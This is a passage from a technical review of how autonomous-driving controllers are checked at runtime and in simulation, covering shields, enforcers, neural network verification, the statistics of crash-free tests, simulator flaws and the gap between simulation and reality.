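This can be stricter than necessary for a neural network that ranks its possible actions. Suppose the gap is again 55 m and a network gives a probability of 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding its speed and 10% to braking. Accelerating fails the check, so a simple override brakes. A shield instead picks the most probable action that passes, and the car holds its speed. Prebet and colleagues tested both methods behind a braking lead vehicle, and neither version crashed in 1,000 simulated drives. The shielded car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps, and the overridden car never did.

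The third method, the Simplex architecture, switches between two complete controllers. Kobayashi and colleagues describe an advanced controller that may be a black box, a simple baseline controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them. In their model, the car has to stop at a chosen place on the shoulder. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if two more cycles of maximum acceleration could leave too little room to stop. It checks two cycles ahead because the advanced controller still acts during the cycle of the switch.

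Checking more cycles ahead increases the required gap. In the example with both cars at 25 m/s and half-second cycles, a one-cycle check permits maximum acceleration at any gap above 58 m, while a two-cycle check would switch controllers at 78 m.

### Enforcing rules that nobody derived from a proof

An enforcer can also use hand-written rules. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) enforces Chinese traffic laws in Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. It intercepts Apollo's planned path before the path reaches the software that controls the car, and calculates the robustness of each rule over the next few seconds of the plan. If the robustness falls below a threshold, REDriver finds the first moment this happens and changes whichever quantity, such as speed or position, would raise the robustness most effectively. In one example, the plan would take the car over the stop line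 as the light turned red, so REDriver takes the position planned for two seconds earlier and moves it back by 7.7 m.

Sun and colleagues tested it at three junctions where Apollo was known to break the traffic-light rules. The table shows how many of 100 simulated runs obeyed the rules.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
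| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 95 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 50 | 43 |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver sometimes reacts too late. With a threshold of 1.0, it alters many valid plans, because a valid plan often has a robustness of exactly 1. The share of plans it changed rose from 3–8% at a threshold of 0.7 to 17–52% at 1.0. REDriver helped less at the T-junction, partly because Apollo has an emergency stop command that overrides the planned path.

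(At the first two junctions, Apollo broke the rules by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver improved its score by making it drive on. The results therefore measure obedience to traffic law, which is not the same as avoiding collisions.)

REDriver is fast, with an average check taking less than 2.5 milliseconds, but Sun and colleagues had to find a good threshold by experiment. It also changes a plan without a model of how the car moves, so nothing guarantees that the car can follow the repaired path.

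*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) applies enforcement to car-following. A cruise controller must keep the gap above 10 m. The paper describes the car as a set of modes, such as accelerating, cruising and decelerating, and specifies the gaps at which each mode is allowed. The enforcer can delay a command, suppress it, or insert one of its own between the controller's one-second steps.

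In their worked example, the lead vehicle travels at a steady 13.9 m/s. The ego vehicle starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, and its faulty controller keeps accelerating. Without enforcement, the gap eventually falls below 10 m. With enforcement, the enforcer steps in four times:

| Time | Gap | Ego speed | Controller's command | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 99 m | 10.0 m/s | Accelerate | Delays it until 1.29 s |
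| 5.22 s | 100 m | 19.4 m/s | None | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.0 s | 79 m | 19.4 m/s | Accelerate | Suppresses it |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | 19.4 m/s | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

When the example ends at 15 s, the gap is 56 m and the ego vehicle is still slowing down. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, which is negligible in a one-second cycle. However, this one drive provides little evidence about emergencies. The lead vehicle drives at constant speed and never brakes, so the braking rule's pre-condition never occurs.

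### Needless interventions

The first intervention in the cruise-control example did not improve safety. The ego vehicle was almost 100 m behind the lead vehicle, slower than it and falling further back, so it could have accelerated at once. The last intervention came very early, since at the 6 m/s² of braking that Sarwar and colleagues assume, the ego vehicle could have matched the lead vehicle's speed while closing the gap by only 2.5 m. They require the enforcer to leave acceptable commands alone, but they define acceptable commands by the modes and distances they specified, so the enforcer can still block a harmless command.

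Because conditions derived from a proof allow for the worst case, they also cause interventions that turn out to be unnecessary. At a gap of 55 m, the two-car condition rules out accelerating at 2 m/s² even if the lead vehicle then keeps a steady speed. As with the RSS distance, assuming gentler braking by the lead vehicle would reduce these interventions but weaken the guarantee.

Enforcement also changes what a simulated test measures, because the result applies to the controller and enforcer together. The recorded drive may contain no violations even if the enforcer corrected the controller every few seconds. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which concerns cruise control, therefore reports how often the filter changed an action and by how much, how abruptly the acceleration varied, and how often the car used its emergency action.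 Its initial records did not give the reason for each emergency action, so readers can't tell which kinds of failure led to these actions.

### Is the fallback safe?

An enforcer that blocks an unsafe action needs a safe one to replace it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, and that an alarm alone is insufficient. In the two-car theorem, the backup is braking at the guaranteed rate, and the three-case condition is the test for switching. Similarly, Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer exists only if every permitted state has at least one available action that leads to another permitted state.

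Other systems have weaker support for their fallbacks. The driving software in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each proposed path and brakes if none is acceptable, but this braking doesn't have to pass the check and carries less assurance than an approved path. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its theory that a workable fallback exists. It also warns that a shield can create unjustified confidence in an unvalidated controller.

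A fallback can be safe and still keep the vehicle from completing its route. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing filters check for local dangers such as collisions, and it adds a check on whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its route. A parked car satisfies the two-car theorem but would fail this check.

### Wrong measurements

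Every check in this section uses measured values, so a faulty radar may cause an enforcer to approve a dangerous action or block a safe one. Sun and colleagues assume that Apollo's sensor data is accurate. Mitsch and Platzer instead include limited measurement errors in the model, so that the monitor's approval is also valid for the true values. If the radar in the earlier example may be wrong by up to 2 m, a reading of 60 m no longer permits acceleration at 2 m/s².

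They treat errors in the car's response the same way. A car on a slippery road may brake less than its controller commands, so the model lets the actual deceleration differ from the command by a limited amount. The monitor can't always measure this difference directly and may have to infer it from changes in speed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that some properties can be proved about a model but not monitored directly in a running system.

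In a simulator, the tester can measure the effect of sensor error by running the same monitor on both the sensor readings and the true positions and speeds. If an action passes on the readings but fails on the true values, the sensor error is either larger than the model allows or missing from the model.

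## Can a controller pass its simulated tests and still be unsafe?

Prebet and colleagues trained a neural network to follow another car, and it avoided a collision in all 1,000 simulated drives behind vehicles that braked hard. They then searched for situations in which the same network would choose a dangerous action. When they simulated those situations, it crashed 8,713 times.

The network was part of their answer to the ABZ 2025 case study. The organisers of ABZ, a conference on formal methods, asked researchers to keep a car safe on a simulated highway. The organisers supplied a written specification, the highway-env simulator and several trained neural networks, including some that had been rewarded for crashing.

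### Searching every state the proof covers

The network takes the cars' positions and speeds and produces three numbers, one each for braking, holding the speed and accelerating. The car then performs the action with the highest number.

A monitor derived from the two-car theorem can check whether the network's chosen action is permitted in the car's current state. Prebet and colleagues wanted to know whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the safe set. The safe set contains the states that satisfy the theorem's loop invariant, in which braking can still prevent a crash.

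In the earlier example with both cars at 25 m/s, a gap of 45 m is long enough for braking but too short for accelerating. If the network accelerates there, that state is a counterexample. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls such states critical, because some actions are too risky and others are not.

Prebet and colleagues searched the safe set with a tool called NCubeV, which analyses whole regions of states at once. This is possible because a typical network consists of simple units, each of which outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Wherever the same units are active, the network's three outputs are linear functions of the speeds and positions. A program can then calculate where "accelerate" beats the other two actions and compare that region with the states in which the theorem permits accelerating. (The theorem's condition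 contains squared speeds, which most tools for checking networks can't handle.)

If the tool finds no counterexample, the theorem applies to the network. Otherwise, the tool can list every region of counterexamples and give a sample state from each. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Two networks

The original network learned to drive in highway-env's default traffic, where the other cars use the Intelligent Driver Model. The retrained network learned among cars that often made emergency stops. The table shows the results for both.

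| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cars covered by the search | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Search time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, default lead vehicle | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, braking lead vehicle | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled drives, braking lead vehicle | 996 | 0 |

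An unsafe action does not always cause a crash, because the network may brake at its next decision or the lead vehicle may never brake hard. The original network crashed much less often behind the default lead vehicle because that vehicle rarely makes an emergency stop. The ego vehicle could have avoided all 538 of those crashes by braking in time.

The 996 crashes came from drives that began in the safe set, so braking could have prevented them too. Unlike in training, the lead vehicle made emergency stops, and the ego vehicle could brake only at its guaranteed rate instead of always having full braking power. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. With the monitor or the shield described earlier, the same network never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

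Prebet and colleagues blame the original network's failures largely on the default traffic. Reinforcement learning typically doesn't teach a network to handle dangerous events that are rare in training. Even a network trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour can break the safety rules, especially in conditions unlike those it trained in, as Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*.

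Prebet and colleagues made emergency stops common when they retrained the network. Each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting one at every decision, which makes at least one stop within ten decisions about 80% likely. They also started 80% of the training drives inside the safe set, assumed that the ego vehicle could always brake at the full 5 m/s², and used a small network with two layers of 16 units.

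The sampled drives suggest that the training worked, since 996 crashes became none. The search shows that it didn't make the network safe. (The numbers of regions can't tell us which network is safer, because the search for the retrained network also covered situations with three, four or five cars.)

### Why 1,000 drives missed the crashes

Prebet and colleagues chose starting states for the sampled drives by letting the simulator generate traffic and keeping only the states inside the safe set. They also reduced the number of cars, because too few states would otherwise have qualified. The sample therefore consisted of situations the simulator tends to produce, and crowded ones were probably rare. But the search covered the whole safe set, including states the simulator almost never generates.

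A network's own driving also limits what a sampled drive can test. A network that usually keeps a long gap spends most of the drive in states where almost any action is safe. The search can check what the network would do at a high speed and much closer to the lead vehicle.

If one in every 10,000 sampled starts leads to a crash, a controller still has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 drives without crashing.

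The 8,713 crashes show that the network can't be trusted throughout the safe set without a monitor. Like the counterexamples for cruise-control code, they don't measure how often the network would crash in traffic, because the search takes a sample state from each region, whether the region covers a wide range of gaps or a few centimetres.

### What zero crashes can establish

We can calculate how much a clean set of drives tells us. If each drive has a probability p of ending in a crash, and the drives are independent, the chance of n drives without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

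(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a network completes 1,000 simulated drives without a crash, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below 0.3%. A network that crashed in 0.3% of drives would have about a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 without a crash, and a network with a higher crash rate would have a smaller chance. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million drives without a crash.

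The bound applies only to drives drawn in the same way as the sample. Prebet and colleagues describe both networks as performing flawlessly in their own simulations, but the original one crashed in 99.6% of drives when the lead vehicle braked and the ego vehicle had weaker brakes. The statistics were still valid, because a low crash rate in default traffic does not limit the crash rate in other traffic.

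The bound is irrelevant when an adversary chooses the starting state. If only one state in 10,000 is dangerous, random traffic will seldom produce it, but someone who wants to cause a crash can choose it every time. Ordinary traffic can have a similar effect, for instance if drivers on a certain slip road always cut in at the distance the network handles worst.

Vacuous passes also weaken the bound. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes hard in only 50 of 1,000 drives and the ego vehicle never crashes. Only those 50 drives test the braking rule, so n is 50 and the bound is about 6%.

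### The same shield with a worse driver

A shield's test results depend on which driver it corrects. Vu (2025) shows this in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* with experiments in highway-env, some of them from earlier work with Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel.

Vu and colleagues describe the highway in the B method, a formal language. Every action in it has a guard, a kind of pre-condition that determines when the action is allowed. A tool called ProB works out once a second which actions are allowed in the current traffic. The network then chooses the allowed action with the highest predicted long-term reward.

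Vu tested two shields on three networks, one of which earned rewards for speeding, changing lanes and crashing. The fixed-distance shield forbids accelerating when the vehicle ahead is less than 40 m away, and also forbids holding the speed when it is less than 30 m away. The RSS shield, which Leuschel developed, calculates the required distance from the vehicles' speeds. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 one-minute drives that ended without a crash. The road had three lanes, so the crashes include some from lane changes.

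| Network | No shield | Fixed-distance shield | RSS shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher penalty for crashing | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Rewarded for crashing | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

With the ordinary network, the two shields look equally good. Their results differ by one crash in 1,000 drives, and one crash in that many drives is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.5%. With the network that tries to crash, the difference is much larger, because that network keeps driving into states that the fixed distances don't cover. A gap of 40 m is plenty at 10 m/s, but at 40 m/s the car covers that distance in its one-second response time.

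Vu draws the same conclusion and warns that the ordinary networks could make both shields seem equally safe. Testing with a hostile driver takes much less computation than running millions of ordinary drives, and it can expose a weak shield in a few minutes of simulated driving. It still can't prove a shield is safe, since a different hostile driver might find other gaps.

Even the perfect scores come from little driving. With the RSS shield, the ordinary network drove about 1,246 km in total. If crashes are equally likely on every kilometre, the data can rule out only crash rates above about one per 415 km. A commuter who drives 40 km a day would cover 415 km in less than two weeks.

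(The RSS shield failed in 1.3% of drives with the hostile network. Vu attributes most of these crashes to driving at top speed with too little distance visible ahead. At 40 m/s, a car that responds after one second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 200 m to stop. The thesis says that the braking distance was shorter than the distance the car could see, but this must be the wrong way round, since a car that can stop within its view would not crash for that reason.)

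Tests can also miss danger because of the rule they check. In the earlier experiments, the safest combination of network and shield avoided a crash in 97.4% of drives but kept the required distances from other vehicles throughout the drive in only 70.5%. In more than a quarter of the drives, the car came too close to another vehicle but did not crash, so a test that checked only for crashes would have passed them.

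### Other answers to the case study

*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, puts a verified program, the enforcer, between the supplied networks and the car. The enforcer commands "slower" whenever the gap is no longer than the RSS distance, and the team used a model checker to prove that it always does so. They then ran 50 drives of up to 100 seconds in each of 24 configurations. The car crashed 210 times without the enforcer and once with it.

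That crash happened on a three-lane road. A network in highway-env receives data on only the four closest vehicles ahead, and in this case all four were in other lanes. The enforcer received no data on the vehicle in its own lane until its car had overtaken one of the others, which was too late to prevent the crash. The proof was still correct, because the enforcer had no gap to measure and so nothing triggered a "slower" command.

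Bombarda and colleagues suggest that the controller's slow rate of one decision per second contributed to the crash. They doubled the rate, reran the 50 original drives and added 50 more, and saw no crash. The explanation is plausible, but 100 clean drives are weak evidence for it. Before the change, one drive in 50 crashed, and if that rate had not changed, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no crash in 100 drives. Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures may remain.

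Their results also include passes that are weak evidence that a controller can follow another vehicle. On a single lane, the supplied network that had not been trained to crash had no collisions without any enforcer, but it tended to slow to a stop after losing sight of the vehicle ahead. With the strictest enforcer, it covered only about 80 m in 100 seconds.

A third answer is to use model checking on every proposed action while the car drives. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, a web page on work by Duong Dinh Tran and colleagues, describes a shield that checks the network's actions from best to worst and accepts the first one that cannot bring the time to collision below 2 seconds before the next check. The page reports that the shield effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads, with little loss of efficiency.

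According to the page, it is enough to ensure safety until the next check. This is true only if a safe action will still be available at that check. Suppose the ego vehicle is closing at 25 m/s on a slower vehicle 75 m ahead, can brake at up to 5 m/s² and checks once a second. If it holds its speed, the gap after one second is 50 m and the time to collision is exactly 2 seconds, so the action passes. But the ego vehicle now needs 62.5 m to match the other vehicle's speed, so it cannot avoid a crash by braking. A loop invariant prevents this by permitting an action only if the car can still stop afterwards.

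### When the simulator and the specification disagree

Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks because the supplied ones did not fit the written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. The supplied networks instead raise or lower a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple controller adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. A proof that relies on "brake" slowing the car doesn't cover such a car, and neither does a proof that an enforcer always commands "slower".

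In Vu's earlier experiments, the lowest target speed was 20 m/s, so choosing "slower" had no effect once the car had reached that speed. Almost all the remaining crashes of the shielded network with the higher penalty happened when it was already choosing "slower" behind an even slower vehicle. Vu lowered the minimum target speed to zero for the later experiments.

A post-condition on each action can reveal this kind of mismatch. In Vu and colleagues' B model, for example, the car's speed must not fall by more than 0.05 m/s after "faster", unless the car crashes. Similarly, the speed must not rise after "slower", so the check would fail as soon as a "brake" command made the car accelerate.

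A small mistake in the settings can change what an action does. Highway-env takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration. If a tester enters the three values −5, 0 and 5 m/s², the simulator uses only the first two and spreads the actions between −5 and 0, so the car cannot accelerate.

The simulator's time step caused another mismatch. When Prebet and colleagues simulated the retrained network's counterexamples, they also checked what would have happened if the ego vehicle had made an emergency stop. The ego vehicle still crashed in 181 cases with the default lead vehicle and 40 with the braking lead vehicle, although according to the theorem, braking keeps it safe. They traced these crashes to the way the simulator calculates motion.

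The simulator moves each car in short steps and treats its speed as constant within a step. If the simulator uses the speed at the start of the step, a braking car travels slightly too far. The table shows how far each vehicle travels before it stops if the ego vehicle starts at 25 m/s, the lead vehicle starts at 10 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s².

| Calculation | Ego vehicle | Lead vehicle | Gap needed |
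|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 62.50 m | 10.00 m | 52.50 m |
| 100 steps per second | 62.63 m | 10.05 m | 52.58 m |
| 10 steps per second | 63.75 m | 10.50 m | 53.25 m |

With a starting gap of 53 m, the ego vehicle should stop half a metre short of the lead vehicle. The simulator reports a crash at 10 steps per second, but not at 100. A coarse time step can also hide a real crash, because it makes the simulator slightly underestimate how far an accelerating car travels.

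Most of the crashes in the table of network results are not of this kind. The 181 and 40 cases are 4% and 0.5% of the retrained network's totals, and in almost all of them the crash that the network itself caused still occurred with smaller steps. A tester can check for the problem by repeating any narrow pass or failure with a smaller step.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. They treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong throughout, which they acknowledge isn't always justified. They could have kept the supplied networks and written a different model in which "brake" lowers a target speed. The specification supported their choice, but many projects have no specification, and without one, a disagreement between a model and a simulator doesn't show which needs to change.

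## When does a verdict from the simulator hold on the road?

Even if a monitor applies a rule correctly to every simulated drive, its verdicts may not hold for the real car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests, describes errors in both directions. A simulator that is easier than the road gives false confidence when a controller passes, and one that is harder produces false alarms, so engineers work on faults that exist only in the simulator.

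In the earlier braking example, both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, 60 m apart. The lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle responds after half a second, brakes at 4 m/s² and stops 8.4 m behind. The simulated drive passes. A real car might not pass, depending on how its brakes work, what the traffic does and what its sensors detect. The simulated run may also have been unusual.

### Brakes and delays

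The simulated ego vehicle brakes at exactly 4 m/s² as soon as its response time ends. If the real car managed only 3.5 m/s² on a wet road, it would need another 11 m to stop and would hit the lead vehicle. A car that passed in simulation would also crash if its real brakes took 0.4 s longer to act than the simulated ones, because at 25 m/s it covers 8.4 m in about a third of a second.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured such differences between a small indoor car and a simulated copy of it. When they sent both cars the same commands, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small in left turns but only 14% too small in right turns. They suspect that the simulated car's steering was tuned on right turns.

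The braking distances seem to match better, at about 16 cm in simulation and 18 cm in reality. However, the simulated car was going about a third slower when it began to brake. If it had braked as hard as the real car, it should have stopped in about half the distance. The error in speed and the error in braking largely cancelled, and they might not cancel at another speed. A tester who wants to trust a simulated braking test should therefore compare the delay, the speed and the deceleration separately. (The "brake" command in highway-env that could make a car accelerate was an extreme case of the same problem.)

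### Traffic that the simulator doesn't produce

If a real lead vehicle braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop in 8 m less, and the ego vehicle would end up only about 60 cm behind it. A tester can allow for this by changing one number. A type of vehicle or behaviour missing from the simulator is harder to notice.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains how it happened. The bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the car's software at first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software wrongly calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

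The faulty software had been in use since 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. The recall covered 300 copies of the driving system. Cruise reported no other collisions from this fault and installed a fix two days after the crash.

A monitor with access to the true positions would have recorded this crash as a failure, because the gap closed to zero. But the simulator would have had to produce the situation first. If it represents every vehicle as a single rigid box, a bus can never hide its own front half, and even a thousand simulated drives behind buses would not expose the fault.

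The recall report doesn't give the speeds or the gap, so we can't tell whether the braking rule would have applied or whether the bus had pulled out inside the safe distance. It does list the conditions for the fault, which a tester could use as a scenario: the car detects both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hides the front section, and within a few seconds the bus slows down close to the car.

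Even traffic the tester requested may be missing from the simulation. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it created. If the lead vehicle never appears, the braking rule passes without being tested.

### True and estimated positions

In a simulator, a monitor can usually read the true position of every vehicle. On a real car, it has only estimates from cameras, radar or other sensors, so the same rule can give a different verdict.

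The dashcam study by Harper and colleagues, in which verdicts flickered after an oncoming car appeared, relied entirely on estimates. They used this formula for the distance to each vehicle:

distance = c × W / w

Here W is the vehicle's real width in metres, w is its width in pixels, and c is a constant for the camera. If c is 1,000 pixels and the lead vehicle is 1.8 m wide, the vehicle is 30 pixels wide in the image at 60 m. If the detection program draws a box 31 pixels wide, the estimated distance is 58.1 m. The safe distance in the braking example is 58.2 m, so with a one-pixel error the braking rule no longer applies and the drive passes vacuously. At 150 m the vehicle is only 12 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by more than 11 m.

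The video contained no speeds either, so Harper and colleagues assumed every vehicle was travelling at its speed limit. Poor detection in light rain caused the flicker. If a detector misses a vehicle completely, the monitor can't tell this from an empty road.

The pass verdicts given before the oncoming car came into view had a similar weakness, because the car was already on the road. A monitor with access to the cars' true positions might have failed the overtake sooner. That verdict would be right about the danger but would rely on information that was not available to a driver or a sensor at the time.

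In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) wrote rules for an object detector's output. One rule requires any object detected with more than 80% confidence, and not near the edge of the image, to have been detected in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence. Another requires the boxes around an object in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. In car-following, the first rule would flag a lead vehicle that the detector loses for a frame and then finds again.

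In CARLA, each check took less than a millisecond with ten objects in view. The rules don't require true positions, so they can also run on a real car. But they test only whether the detections are consistent, so a detector that always places the lead vehicle 5 m too far away could pass both rules.

### Runs that do not repeat

A simulator is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same run. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call determinism a key assumption of simulation-based testing. Without it, a tester may be unable to replay a crash to find its cause.

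CARLA runs on a game engine, and game developers care more about smooth play than exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much CARLA's runs vary. They ran six short scenes 1,000 times each, with vehicles and pedestrians following fixed routes near a junction. They recorded the position of each vehicle and pedestrian every 0.1 s, then calculated the standard deviation of each position across the runs. They also loaded the computer's processors by up to 95% by running other programs at the same time.

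The limit is 1 cm, because 1 m would be too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss. The table shows the largest standard deviation in each scene. The last column leaves out everything after a collision and all runs at more than 75% load.

| Scene | All data | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
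| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, second vehicle nearby | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians collide | Almost zero | Almost zero |

In the fourth scene, the second vehicle was not in the collision, but its position also began to vary between runs about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend ending a run at the first collision and keeping the load at or below 75%. Ending the run there doesn't change the verdict on the braking rule, since a collision with the lead vehicle has already determined it.

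A small standard deviation can hide a rare outlier. If 999 runs were identical and one was 30 cm off, the standard deviation would be less than 1 cm. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost exactly and three were off by more than about 10 cm.

Even a variation of 59 cm could not reverse a pass with a margin of 8.4 m, although it could reverse one where the ego vehicle stops exactly at the required gap. But the vehicles in these scenes followed fixed routes, whereas a driving controller can magnify a small difference. Suppose that a 1 cm change in the gap makes the controller brake one decision later. At 25 m/s, the vehicle travels 1.25 m farther before braking if the controller decides every 0.05 s, and 25 m farther if it decides once a second, which would turn the pass with the 8.4 m margin into a crash.

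Later studies examined whether simulator verdicts are repeatable. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, ran driving scenarios in CARLA. About a third were potentially flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), which attributes the flakiness to unintended causes such as bugs in the simulator and its graphics engine. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also found that flaky tests were common in two simulators and five test set-ups.

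The system being tested can also behave randomly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a lift controller whose results vary even in a deterministic simulator, because the controller uses a randomised search to assign lifts.

A tester who reruns a failed scenario and sees it pass can't dismiss the failure. If the ego vehicle crashes in 20% of runs, three reruns will all pass about half the time, and the tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. For such a scenario, the failure rate is more informative than any single verdict.

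*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in several simulators and looking for failures on which they agree. This helps filter out faults specific to one simulator, but not errors caused by a simplification they all share. If every simulator models a bus as one rigid box, for example, they will all miss the Cruise fault.

### From the simulator to a test track

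The most direct way to check whether a verdict holds is to repeat the test with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a Lincoln saloon running the Apollo driving software at a California test site that they had also recreated in a simulator. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The rule required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre.

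About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs broke the rule. Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of the simulated cases (two unsafe, three marginally safe and two clearly safe) on the track with a dummy pedestrian, in 23 runs.

| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Same verdict on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, including marginal cases | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

With only eight runs, the true rate for unsafe verdicts could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. One of the five unsafe track runs ended in a collision after Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

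Only one case that was safe in simulation failed on the track. The car kept 5.9 m away in simulation, but on the track it came within 1.9 m in the first run and kept about 6 m away in the other two. Track runs of the same case can differ, so a single run can't show whether the simulator was right.

Some of the mismatches came from the track equipment, such as a dummy that a person had to start by hand at the end of a countdown. Other possible causes were GPS errors, sparser laser-scanner data in the simulator, and differences in computer speed. When Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs with the measured timings, the simulated paths still differed from the real ones. Five runs of the same simulation also differed from each other. Because the simulator itself was deterministic, the researchers concluded that this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

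The Apollo version dates from January 2019, so these percentages can't be used to judge current systems. The 2025 experiment with the small indoor car is a more recent comparison. In it, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems on courses with stationary obstacles. The modular system detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it. The end-to-end system is a neural network, trained on real images, that converts camera images directly into driving commands.

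They ran the courses in up to four ways: with the real car, entirely in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where the real car drives while a program adds simulated objects to its real sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed because the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
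|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, harder course, given true obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation gave false confidence in the first and last rows and a false alarm in the third. On an easier course, every run succeeded in all four set-ups, so a tester who tried only that course would have thought the simulator was accurate.

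The second row suggests that detection errors caused the modular system's failures. The real car failed in four of the eight runs where the planner did not receive the true obstacle positions, and in none of the runs where it did. If the true positions made no difference, the chance of all four failures falling in the runs without them would be only about 4%. The simulated depth sensor's data was too clean to cause the detection errors that the real sensor caused.

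The experiment involved no moving lead vehicle, and the car drove at less than 1 m/s, so the numbers don't apply to car-following on a highway. The mixed-reality method might still be useful there. A tester could add a virtual lead vehicle to a real car's sensor data and make the virtual vehicle brake at 8 m/s² without risking a collision with a real one. The result would still depend on how realistic the virtual vehicle was in the sensor data.

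Few studies compare verdicts in this way. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 survey, 107 compared sensor data or detections, 96 compared driving behaviour, such as speeds and paths, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates (how often the driving system had to hand over control). About three quarters of the studies tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but making images or traffic more realistic doesn't show that the verdicts will agree.

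### Using each method to test the others

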